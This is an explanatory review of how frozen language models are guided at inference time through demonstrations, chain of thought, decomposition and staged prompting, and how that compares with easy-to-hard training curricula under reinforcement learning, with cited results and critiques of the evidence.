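# Guiding the reasoning of frozen language models at inference time, compared with training-time curricula

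## What is a frozen model, and what does it mean to guide one?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and continues it. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Developers set the weights through training. The model predicts the next word throughout a huge body of text, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference comes after training, when someone gives the model a question and it answers.

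A frozen model is one whose weights do not change, as is ordinarily the case during inference. Most language models also lack an editable long-term memory, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. So if someone explains a mistake to a frozen model, the explanation helps only while it remains in the model's input. A new conversation starts with the same weights and without the explanation.

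Guidance means anything outside the weights that steers how a frozen model works on a problem. Much of it is wording in the prompt, the text the model receives. The rest comes from a scaffold, a program around the model that sends prompts, runs tools and stores results. The alternative is to train the model further. If the training problems are given in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard, this is called a training-time curriculum. Both approaches are meant to help a model solve problems it would otherwise fail.

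### Learning from the prompt

Around 2020, the usual way to fit a language model to a new job was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of that job. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, they tried a method that needs far fewer examples and puts them in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, or demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, which for GPT-3 meant roughly 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, with the same weights in all three runs.

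Brown and colleagues called this effect of the prompt on a model's behaviour in-context learning. "Learning" may be too strong a word, because they left open whether the model picks up a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one it saw in training. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, still called the mechanism unclear. In the survey's notation, the model answers a question x by giving each candidate answer y a score f(y, C, x) and returning the candidate with the highest score. C is the context, meaning the instruction and the demonstrations. The weights fix the function f, but a user who cannot change the weights can still change C.

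### Reasoning on request and reasoning by default

Demonstrations that gave only questions and answers helped little with problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a chain of thought to each demonstration, which spelled out in ordinary language the intermediate steps leading to the final answer. Eight such demonstrations more than doubled the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with demonstrations without them.

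Two control experiments in the same work suggest that this helps only when the model writes real reasoning steps before its answer. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. This added text but no content, and accuracy stayed near the baseline. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, and accuracy again barely changed.

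In 2022, users had to ask for step-by-step work, but a reasoning model does it by default because its training rewarded correct solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how one such model, R1-Zero, was trained. For each question, the system sampled 16 solutions and scored them on whether the final answer was correct and whether the layout followed the rules, but not on the reasoning itself. It then adjusted the weights to make solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. The prompt told the model to reason before answering but included no worked examples or advice on how to proceed. Over the run, the solutions grew steadily longer and came to include more checking and more alternative approaches. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

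This guidance had since been trained into the weights. A later model may already do unprompted what a 2022 model needed its user's help to do, so the age and type of the model matter in any experiment on guidance.

### One word problem, four treatments

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. The task is to work out how many apples it has now, and the answer is 9. Current models solve this easily, so the example can show how each kind of guidance works but not how much it helps.

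Asked directly, the model receives the question and nothing else. Whatever procedure it follows comes from the weights.

A demonstration is a different problem, already solved, placed at the start of the prompt. In an illustration from Wei and colleagues, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the demonstration gives only Roger's total, 11, the model wrongly answers 27 to the cafeteria problem. When the demonstration includes the working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Roger's problem contains no subtraction, so the model must already have been able to subtract. The demonstration prompted it to write out the steps.

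Decomposition, or splitting the problem into subproblems, goes further because the model works on a smaller question before the whole problem. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do this in two stages. The first prompt has the model break the problem into easier questions. For the cafeteria problem, the only one might be how many apples remained after lunch. In the second stage, the model answers that question, getting 3, and then receives a new prompt with the small question, its answer and the original question, so it only has to add 3 + 6. Demonstrations show the model how to carry out each stage, and neither stage involves training.

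The fourth treatment puts an easier problem first. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) have a model write a "stepping stone", a simpler problem related to the target. Here it could be a cafeteria that has 5 apples, uses 2 and buys 1. The solver works that out in a separate call, and the easier problem and its solution then go into the prompt before the real problem. Unlike decomposition, which uses the 3 apples left after lunch in the final sum, this treatment carries over only the method, not the easier problem's answer of 4. That method may be wrong, since Hu and colleagues treat the solution to the easier problem as correct without checking it.

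They also fine-tune the model that writes the stepping stones but leave the solver unchanged. So a solver can be frozen even when the model that guides it has been fine-tuned.

### What a curriculum is, and what can be put in order

The idea of going from easy to hard is much older in training than in prompting. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, trace it back at least to 1993 and describe it informally as starting small, with easier aspects of a task, and then raising the difficulty. Their formal definition concerns the chance that training draws a given example. Let P(z) be the probability of drawing example z from the full set of training material, and let λ run from 0 at the start of the curriculum to 1 at its end. At each point every example has a weight Wλ(z) between 0 and 1 (a weight on the example, unrelated to the weights of the network), and training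 draws from the distribution

Qλ(z) ∝ Wλ(z) P(z).

The sequence is a curriculum if it meets three conditions. The entropy of Qλ, which measures how widely the draws are spread, must keep rising. No example's weight may fall. Every weight must equal 1 at the end, so that the model trains on the full material.

For example, a training set might contain a hundred equally likely arithmetic problems, twenty of which need only one step. A simple curriculum first gives those twenty a weight of 1 and the rest 0, then later gives all hundred a weight of 1. The entropy of the distribution over problems rises from about 4.3 bits to about 6.6, and the easy problems remain in the training data throughout.

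None of the three conditions involves difficulty, so a sequence that began with the twenty hardest problems would satisfy them equally well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition leaves "easy" unspecified, and they choose a measure of it for each experiment. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) gives a more general definition that drops all three conditions and counts any sequence of reweightings of the training material as a curriculum.

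None of this mathematics applies directly to a frozen model, which has no training distribution to reweight. Writers on inference borrow the ordering from easy to hard, and they apply the word "curriculum" to quite different things.

When a model trains on an ordered series of problems, each problem changes its weights slightly. After training, the model keeps the changed weights but not the problems or their order.

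A model can use all the demonstrations in a prompt as it answers, and their order is their position in the text. Dong and colleagues list one method, ICCL, that ranks demonstrations from simple to complex. Ordering them this way creates an in-context curriculum.

Giving a frozen model tasks one after another looks most like schooling, because the model finishes each task before it receives the next. Hu and colleagues call a series of stepping-stone tasks like this a "test-time curriculum". If the model's results on earlier tasks determine which task comes next, the procedure is adaptive task sequencing. But the model's weights don't change between tasks, so doing easy tasks first can help with a hard one only if the scaffold saves text from them, such as a solution, a piece of code or a note, and places it in the next prompt.

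The subproblems in least-to-most prompting are also solved in sequence, but they are ordered by dependency. The cafeteria's final count is calculated from the count after lunch, so the count after lunch comes first, regardless of which is harder to find.

### The claimed gap

Cheng, Wang and colleagues argue in *EvoCurr* (August 2025) that most curriculum strategies serve the training phase, and that retraining is impractical for someone who uses a model zero-shot or few-shot. They say this leaves "a gap in methods that can adaptively guide reasoning at inference time". To fill it, they propose a system in which one model sets a series of tasks for another and adjusts their difficulty based on the second model's results.

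The point about retraining is easy to accept, since a user who reaches a model only through a company's service cannot alter its weights, and a person with one hard problem seldom has a training set for it. The gap is a claim about what researchers have and have not built, and Cheng and colleagues state it in their introduction without a count of the literature. The claim also depends heavily on the word "adaptively". Least-to-most prompting has guided frozen models at inference since 2022, but it goes through the same two stages regardless of how well the model is doing.

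The practical differences between the two approaches are clearer than the state of the literature:

| | Training-time curriculum | Guidance at inference |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights | The prompts, and whatever the scaffold stores |
| What persists afterwards | The new weights, in every later use of the model | Nothing, unless someone saves the text and supplies it again |
| What feedback it needs | A correct answer or a score for the training problems | None for a fixed series of prompts; a result after each task if the sequence adapts |
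| Who can do it | Whoever holds the weights and can afford to train | Any user who can send a prompt |
| When the cost falls | Once, before use | On every problem |

Some methods combine features of inference-time guidance and training. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that most developers deploy agents (models that act over many steps) frozen because repeated training is expensive. Its own agent keeps its weights fixed but stores what it learns from experience in an external memory, so one task can affect later ones. Test-time training updates the weights on material related to the problem just before the model answers, so the model is no longer frozen even though the update happens at inference.

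The row on cost will probably matter most to people choosing between the two methods. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and sampled 512 solutions in each, about 5.3 million in all. It paid for those once, but every user of a reasoning model also pays for the longer answers that such training produces. A single stepping stone costs far less, but it takes three calls to the model instead of one: to write the easier problem, to solve it and to solve the target. The two extra calls hardly matter to someone with a single hard problem, but a company that poses the same kind of problem a million times pays for two million extra calls, and training may then be cheaper.

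## What do curricula do during training, and do they work?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which reinforces solutions that score above their group's average. GRPO is now widely used to train reasoning models. The difficulty of training problems matters under GRPO because a model learns nothing from problems it always fails or always solves, whereas a model that imitates worked solutions can learn from any problem that has one.

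### Groups of answers that carry no signal

Suppose a program checks each answer and gives it a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then gives answer i an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about +2.5 and each wrong answer gets about −0.35. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the computing time spent on the eight answers is wasted. The same happens if all eight are right.

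How often this happens depends on p, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. In a group of k independent answers, all are right with probability pᵏ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With k = 8 and p = 0.01, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 0.923, so only about 8% of groups are mixed. At p = 0.5, about 99% are. *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives 33.7% for both very hard problems (p = 0.05) and very easy ones (p = 0.95), because the formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p. Larger groups don't solve the problem. At p = 0.01, a group of 16 is mixed about 15% of the time but requires twice as many answers, so each mixed group still takes a little over 100 answers on average.

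The waste is large in practice. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had an untrained Qwen3-1.7B (a small open model from Alibaba) answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. On 51.4% of them, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model only on 190 problems where 512 sampled answers had all agreed. The advantages vanished, and the updates came mostly from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

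So there is a good argument for a curriculum. A problem with p = 0.01 is nearly useless at the start, but it becomes one of the most useful in the set if practice on easier problems raises p to 0.5. The argument therefore depends on practice carrying over from the easy problems to the hard ones.

### E2H Reasoner: fading out the easy tasks

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, built a training schedule called E2H Reasoner. They first sort the training problems into four levels: trivial, easy, medium and hard. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the level depends on the number of operations. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, it depends on the length of the plan. For problems without such a measure, they sample 20 answers to each problem and sort the problems by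 error rate.

Training then draws from all four levels, in proportions that shift over time. Number the levels j = 0 to 3, and let t be the current training step out of T. The schedule computes a position

x = 3(t/T)^β

and gives level j a weight of exp(−(x − j)²/2σ²), then scales the weights into probabilities. The setting β controls how fast the position moves away from the easy end, and σ controls how widely the draws spread around it. With both at 0.5, training begins with 88% trivial problems and 12% easy ones. A quarter of the way through, x has reached 1.5, so easy and medium problems make up 49% each and trivial ones less than 1%. By the end, 88% are hard.

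Parashar and colleagues also tried a gentler cosine schedule, which passes through an even mix of the four levels at the halfway point. On Blocksworld, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights trained this way solved every trivial and easy problem but no hard ones. They attribute the failures on hard problems to overfitting, in which a model that sees too many easy tasks learns to give short answers that work only on those tasks.

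With the faster schedule, the same model solved 41.0% of hard Countdown problems, compared with 18.1% after training on a uniform random mix. The gains were smaller on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, rising from 46.3% to 48.7% on the hard level and from 25.7% to 27.6% on a still harder level kept out of the training data. The Blocksworld result is more doubtful. Parashar and colleagues report the best of three settings of β and σ for each task. On hard Blocksworld problems, the best setting reached 32.9%, but the other two reached 10.5% and 2.0%. Uniform mixing scored 21.1% in one of their tables and 26.3% in another, so someone who picked one of the three settings at random would probably have done worse than with no curriculum.

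Their clearest result is about which problems to include rather than how to order them. Before training, the small Qwen model solved 4% of trivial Blocksworld problems and none at the other levels. After training on easy, medium and hard problems in random order, it still solved no hard ones. Adding trivial problems to the mix, still in random order, raised its success rate on hard problems to 21.1%.

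They also prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on the hard task, but the proof assumes that direct training needs m times as many samples as the curriculum's last stage. In their three-stage example, the curriculum needs fewer samples if m is above about 1.77. Experiments would have to show whether a real task meets that condition.

### Self-Evolving Curriculum: letting results choose

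A timetable moves on whether or not the model has learned anything. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, replaced it with a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while playing them. Here each difficulty level is a machine, and the payout is how much the model seems to learn from it. The payouts drift as the model improves, so the algorithm has to keep checking. It works as follows:

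1. Every category c starts with a score Q(c) of zero.
2. To fill a batch, the program draws categories with probability proportional to exp(Q(c)/τ), then picks a random problem from each category drawn. A higher τ spreads the draws more evenly.
3. The model answers each problem several times, and GRPO updates the weights.
4. For each category in the batch, the program computes r(c), the average size of the advantages, ignoring their sign.
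5. It replaces Q(c) with αr(c) + (1 − α)Q(c), where α sets how much the latest result counts, and returns to step 2.

The algorithm rates problems by the size of the advantage because that size scales the change to the weights. For right-or-wrong rewards, Chen and colleagues show that its expected value is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. This is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.6 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.2 at p = 0.01, so the algorithm favors problems that the model solves about half the time. It isn't programmed to go from easy to hard, but the average difficulty of the problems it chose rose during training, and it chose harder problems for a larger model.

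Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on the three easiest levels of three puzzles and tested them on the fourth level. For the 3B model, the bandit beat random order by 6 points on Countdown, 6 on Zebra puzzles (logic grids) and 7 on ARC-1D (inferring a rule from strings of numbers). For the 7B model, it gained 3 points on Zebra and lost 1 or 2 on the others. They suggest that a stronger model can already tackle the harder problems and needs the curriculum less. Their 33% relative gain on AIME 2024 with the 3B model is a rise from 7.5% to 10.0% on a 30-problem competition, or less than one extra problem.

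Comparisons like these can also mislead because choosing problems with mixed results makes the weight updates larger, so a learning rate that suits random order may not suit the curriculum. Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate separately for each method, across ten batch configurations and 168 training runs. The adaptive method sorted problems into nine bins by how many of eight answers the untrained model got right, then tracked which bins were currently giving mixed results. It improved accuracy in seven of the ten configurations. The best score rose from 41.6% to 42.9%, against 37.5% before training. Choosing problems only once, before training, recovered half to two thirds of the gain, so much of the benefit comes from avoiding useless problems.

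### What a model can provably save by choosing its own problems

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about the same idea in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). They call it an autocurriculum, in which the model's own results determine which problems it trains on next.

In their first setting, a teacher writes full solutions and a program checks final answers, which takes much less effort. Their algorithm trains a first model until it is right about three quarters of the time. The program finds the problems this model gets wrong, the teacher writes solutions for a sample weighted towards those problems, and a second model trains on those solutions. After several rounds, the models vote on each answer. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so the number of rounds grows only with the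 logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the final error rate allowed.

Without an autocurriculum, the teacher has to write on the order of d/ε solutions, where d measures the complexity of the class of models and ε is the target error rate. With an autocurriculum, the teacher writes only about d solutions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising the target from 99% to 99.9% accuracy therefore requires ten times as many solutions without an autocurriculum, but barely any more with one. The number of problems to check still grows with d/ε even with an autocurriculum.

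The second setting has no teacher and is closer to reinforcement learning. For each problem, the starting model must have at least a 1/C chance of finding the correct reasoning. The number of solutions the models have to generate falls from on the order of dC/ε to on the order of dC + d/ε. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, it falls from 100,000d to 1,100d, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

These savings depend on strong assumptions. Some model in the class must be able to answer every problem correctly, and the checker must never be wrong. The sharpest results also require that each problem has a single correct answer and that the models are deterministic. For models that sample their answers, as language models usually do, the supervised theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of a correct answer on nearly every problem. The reinforcement result also excludes problems that the starting model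 cannot solve at all, which are the ones where a curriculum would help most. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The theorems also give no reason to order problems from easy to hard. They assume nothing about difficulty, and the algorithm focuses on problems the current models get wrong. They support choosing problems by the models' results, unlike the ordered curriculum of Bengio and colleagues.

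### Experiments on order alone

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues tested the effect of problem order directly in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (March 2026). They used six models with 0.6 to 9 billion weights and generated new problems that no model could have seen before. Some were arithmetic word problems, graded by the number of inference steps or quantities. Others were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, graded by the number of characters. The models trained on the easier levels and were then tested on harder ones. Mordig and colleagues compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, in both supervised and reinforcement training, with the same number of weight updates each time.

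Mordig and colleagues found no robust advantage for any training order. For one type of word problem, they used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of one to five steps. On chains of eleven or more steps, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3% before training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after training from easy to hard. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 44%, 87% and 87%. They measured final accuracy, so a curriculum might still have reached the same accuracy sooner.

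In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (ACL 2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues did find differences. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 20,000 worked mathematics problems, changing only the order. They sorted the problems by ten measures, including the number of reasoning steps and the model's own uncertainty, each in ascending and descending order. On GSM8K, Llama scored 62.5% after random order, 60.4% with the fewest steps first and 70.9% with the most steps first. Gemma showed the opposite pattern on MATH, scoring 21.7% after random order, 25.8% with the fewest steps first and 19.5% with the most first. For Mistral on MATH, none of the 20 orders beat random.

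Jia and colleagues conclude that the best direction depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. Noise could explain a good part of the pattern. Twenty orders, three models and five benchmarks make 300 comparisons with random order, and a score near 60% on 512 test problems has a standard error of about two points. Chance could plausibly produce one or two gaps as wide as Llama's. Even if the effects are real, someone training a new model could not tell from these results which direction to choose.

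Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that training in stages can hurt performance. They trained a very small model (107 million weights) from scratch on synthetic puzzles, then gave it reinforcement training on a fixed budget of 220,000 tasks. A uniform mix of tasks beat a three-stage curriculum, which beat a six-stage one. The curricula helped on harder puzzles but did worse overall. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the changes of stage, when the model forgets some of what it learned earlier and uses part of the task budget to adapt.

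### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "curriculum", which covers strict blocks of rising difficulty as well as gradual and adaptive schemes. The table gives the percentage correct after reinforcement training.

| Experiment | Random mix | Easy to hard in blocks | Gradual or adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parashar and colleagues: Qwen2.5 1.5B, hard Countdown | 18.1 | 31.5 | 41.0 |
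| Parashar and colleagues: Llama 3.2 3B, hard Countdown | 47.9 | 11.2 | 46.5 |
| Chen and colleagues: Qwen2.5 3B, hardest Countdown | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Chen and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B, hardest Countdown | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Mordig and colleagues: Llama 3.2 1B, chains of 11 or more steps | 27 | 28 | not tested |
| Koyluoglu: Qwen3 1.7B, mathematics | 41.6 | not tested | 42.9 |

Strict blocks are risky. They raised one model's Countdown score by 13 points and lowered another's by 37, which fits Zhu and colleagues' account of forgetting. Gradual and adaptive schemes are safer, but they clearly beat random order in only two of these rows.

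The starting success rate probably explains much of the rest. The small Qwen model solved 0.1% of hard Countdown problems before training. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are mixed, so a curriculum has a lot of missing signal to restore. Mordig and colleagues' smallest Llama started out solving between 39% and 95% of the step-chain problems at each level it trained on. At 39%, about 98% of groups are mixed, so there was hardly any missing signal to restore.

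This can't be the full explanation, though. On the other type of word problem, the same Llama started at 4% on the hardest training level and reached 94% whether the problems came in random order or followed the curriculum. A random mix includes easy problems throughout training, and that may be all the model needs. That would also fit the Blocksworld result, where adding trivial problems mattered more than any schedule. For models of this size (none had more than 9 billion weights), the evidence for including problems the model can sometimes solve is much stronger than the evidence for putting them in order.

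### Making the easier problems out of the hard one

Mixing easy problems into training helps only if there are easy problems available that lead to the hard ones. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to create them, called SCRL. A separate language model receives a hard problem with its reference solution and turns the intermediate results into four increasingly hard questions, the last of which is the original problem. Each question has an answer that a program can check.

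During training, the model sees all four questions in one prompt and answers them in order. Every answer after the first mistake counts as wrong, so if only the third answer is wrong, the fourth is marked wrong too. GRPO then compares answers across runs separately for each question position, and uses each comparison to update the model only on the text of that answer. Half of the sampled runs use the original problem alone, because that is what the model will face in a test.

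By the mixed-group formula, a problem with p = 0.01 gives a mixed group of eight about 8% of the time, but if its first subproblem has p = 0.5, the model almost always gets some signal from that part. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that the weakest part of the training signal approaches zero as the success rate on the original problem does, while subproblems of middling difficulty keep it above a fixed floor. The theorem assumes subproblems of this difficulty, so in practice the benefit depends on the model that writes them.

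Jiang and colleagues trained on 1,024 hard competition problems and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks. Compared with plain GRPO, their method raised the average score from 30.9% to 35.0% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.4% to 38.3% for Qwen3-14B-Base and from 15.7% to 16.4% for Llama 3.2 3B.

Jiang and colleagues ran control experiments with the 4B model on five of the benchmarks. Plain GRPO averaged 40.3% and the full method 44.2%. Training on the subproblems as 4,096 separate questions gave 41.7%, so extra questions explain only part of the gain. Another control kept the four questions in the prompt but rewarded only the final answer. It gave 43.9%, nearly all of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from laying out the steps in the prompt, rather than from the separate rewards for each subproblem that Jiang and colleagues credit.

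Order may matter more when the easy problems are components of the hard ones. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), which also trains on decomposed mathematics problems, reports that going from easy to hard beat random order by 9.4 points. The gap was 16 points on the hardest level and 1 on the easiest, and going from hard to easy did worst. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), the sequel to the autocurriculum paper, the learner itself cuts long problems into short stretches, trains models on those, and combines the models to solve the original problems.

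SCRL derives its subproblems from reference solutions, which a training set can supply. A new problem given to a frozen model comes without a reference solution, so the model has to work out how to split the problem before solving it.

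## How do decomposition and staged prompting work?

Least-to-most prompting is the base case, and most later designs change either who splits the problem or when. The prompt designer can decide the split in advance, let the model decide, or give the model a few sample splits to follow. Some systems settle the whole split before solving anything, while others use each answer to choose the next subproblem.

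### Least-to-most prompting, call by call

In least-to-most prompting, the model first splits a problem into subproblems, then solves them one at a time. Zhou and colleagues start the splitting prompt with fixed examples of how to split a problem and end it with the new problem. Each solving prompt starts with fixed examples of solving, then lists the subproblems already answered, with the model's answers, and ends with the next subproblem.

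Their simplest test is last-letter concatenation, in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a list. The solving examples come in pairs. One works out "think, machine" from scratch and gets "ke". The next starts from "ke", adds the "g" of "learning" and gets "keg". For the list "worm, jackson, widow, car", the scaffold makes four calls:

1. It sends the sample splits and the four-word list. The model returns three lists to work through: "worm, jackson", then "worm, jackson, widow", then all four words.
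2. It sends the solving examples and "worm, jackson". The model finds the last letters, m and n, and answers "mn".
3. It sends the solving examples, the first list with its answer "mn", and then "worm, jackson, widow". The model adds w and answers "mnw".
4. It sends everything from the third call, the answer "mnw", and the full list. The model adds r and answers "mnwr".

From the third call on, the model only has to find one letter and add it to a string it already has. Nothing checks that string, so an error in the second call would carry through to the final answer.

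Zhou and colleagues tested 500 random lists of each length with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same two example lists but worked out each one from scratch. When the examples included no reasoning, the model got every list wrong.

| Words in the list | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (% correct) | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
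| Least-to-most (% correct) | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |

If each word after the first carries the same independent risk of error, the least-to-most scores imply that the model handles each added word correctly about 98% of the time on four-word lists and 97% on twelve-word lists. For chain of thought, the figure drops from 94% to 90%. Splitting seems to keep each word about equally easy to handle however long the list is, whereas a single chain makes more errors per word as it grows. Most of the errors that remain with splitting are slips in joining, such as adding "w" to "dte" and getting "dte" again.

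Even with eight examples, chain of thought remained less accurate than least-to-most prompting, reaching 38.4% on twelve words. But least-to-most prompting is repetitive. A twelve-word list produces eleven lists to solve, with 77 words in total, and each prompt repeats all the earlier lists with their answers.

### SCAN and the word problems

The best-known result for least-to-most prompting comes from SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions, such as "look thrice after jump" into JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In its hardest version, the test commands translate into longer sequences than any in the training data. With least-to-most prompting, the model splits "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", then translates them in order.

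This method got 99.7% of the commands right, against 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7% for examples without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues report that it needed just 14 examples, while specialised systems trained on more than 15,000, but their count leaves out another eight examples that teach the model to split commands. The 14 teach it to translate them. Chain-of-thought prompting used the same 14, so the gap between the two methods comes entirely from the splitting and the eight examples that teach it.

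SCAN commands are easy to split, however. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, note that the commands come from about 20 grammar rules and a vocabulary of about 20 words, so the right split follows almost mechanically from the wording.

On GSM8K's word problems it does not, and the gain was much smaller:

| Steps in the expected solution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more | All |
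|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (% correct) | 76.7 | 67.3 | 59.4 | 39.1 | 60.9 |
| Least-to-most (% correct) | 74.5 | 68.9 | 59.7 | 45.2 | 62.4 |

Here Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages into a single prompt with one worked example. The model listed the subquestions and then answered them in the same response. The experiment therefore measures the value of listing subquestions first, but not what separate calls would have added.

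They also found that when a person split the failed problems by hand, the model could solve nearly all of them, so the hard part of these problems was finding the split. The results on DROP, a reading test with many numerical questions, fit this explanation. Zhou and colleagues think most of its questions are trivial to split, and least-to-most prompting raised accuracy there from 59.6% to 73.4% on passages about football and from 74.8% to 82.5% on the rest.

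Example decompositions also transfer poorly between subjects. Examples that teach a model to split word problems do not teach it to split commonsense questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so the designer has to write new ones.

### Planning the whole split first

Some prompts avoid the need for new examples by including none. By 2023, researchers knew that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made GPT-3 write out its reasoning. For *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked 100 arithmetic problems answered this way and found 12 that went wrong because the model skipped a step. They replaced the sentence with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. The model writes the plan and the solution in one response, whereas least-to-most prompting passes output from one call to the next.

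With text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, average accuracy on six arithmetic benchmarks rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer prompt, which added instructions to list the variables and take care with the calculations, reached 76.7%, close to the 77.6% the model scored with hand-written demonstrations. The extra instructions added more to the score than the plan did, but the plan seems to be necessary. When Wang and colleagues asked the model to list the variables and left out the plan, it did worse than with the original sentence.

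A second call then asks the model to extract the final answer from its own reasoning. This is the simplest form of staged prompting, a fixed series of prompts with different jobs that the designer sets once for all problems. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) usually extracted answers with a program that looked for the number after the words "answer is", but the model often phrased its conclusion differently. Having GPT-3 extract the answer in a separate call raised the GSM8K score from 36% to 50.6%, though the reasoning was no better. A staged method can therefore beat a single prompt by a wide margin just because it records answers more reliably.

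Least-to-most prompting also needed changes to handle more natural language. Drozdov and colleagues worked on CFQ, a benchmark in which the model translates English questions into database queries. Splitting a CFQ question requires grammatical analysis, and the queries use more than 50 types and relations, too many to demonstrate in one prompt. The model also can't translate phrases in isolation, because the same phrase, such as "a art director" (the benchmark's wording), can translate differently in different questions.

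Their version, dynamic least-to-most prompting, works in three stages:

1. A series of prompts has the model parse the question by marking its clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases. The result is a tree.
2. A program compares this tree with the trees of 1,000 stored examples and picks between 4 and 35 that together cover as many of its parts as possible.
3. The scaffold turns the tree into a sequence of complete questions of increasing length. The model translates them in order and sees its earlier translations each time.

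When the question is what an art director employed by two companies produced, the sequence includes the simpler question of what an art director produced. Every item is a full sentence, which gives each phrase the context it needs.

The method translated 95.0% of CFQ questions correctly, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, which was trained on the full set of about 96,000 examples. On a sample of 500 questions, it scored 94.4%, compared with 87.2% for chain of thought, even with 16 chain-of-thought answers pooled for each question. Some of the seven-point difference may come from better examples, because those in the chain-of-thought prompt were selected by shared words instead of by matching trees.

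### Choosing the next step from the last answer

Planning everything first is awkward when a later question depends on an earlier answer. To find out when the author of a book was born, for example, a model needs the author's name before it can ask for the birth date. Language models often answer each of the two simple questions correctly but get the combined one wrong, and the share of cases in which this happens is called the *compositionality gap*. Press and colleagues measured it in GPT-3 in 2022, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms it in newer models, including Llama 3.

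Press and colleagues proposed self-ask as a remedy. The model writes a follow-up question, answers it, then decides whether to write another. A search engine can supply the intermediate answers instead of the model. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), self-ask beat ordinary chain of thought by a few percentage points on three benchmarks made for such questions.

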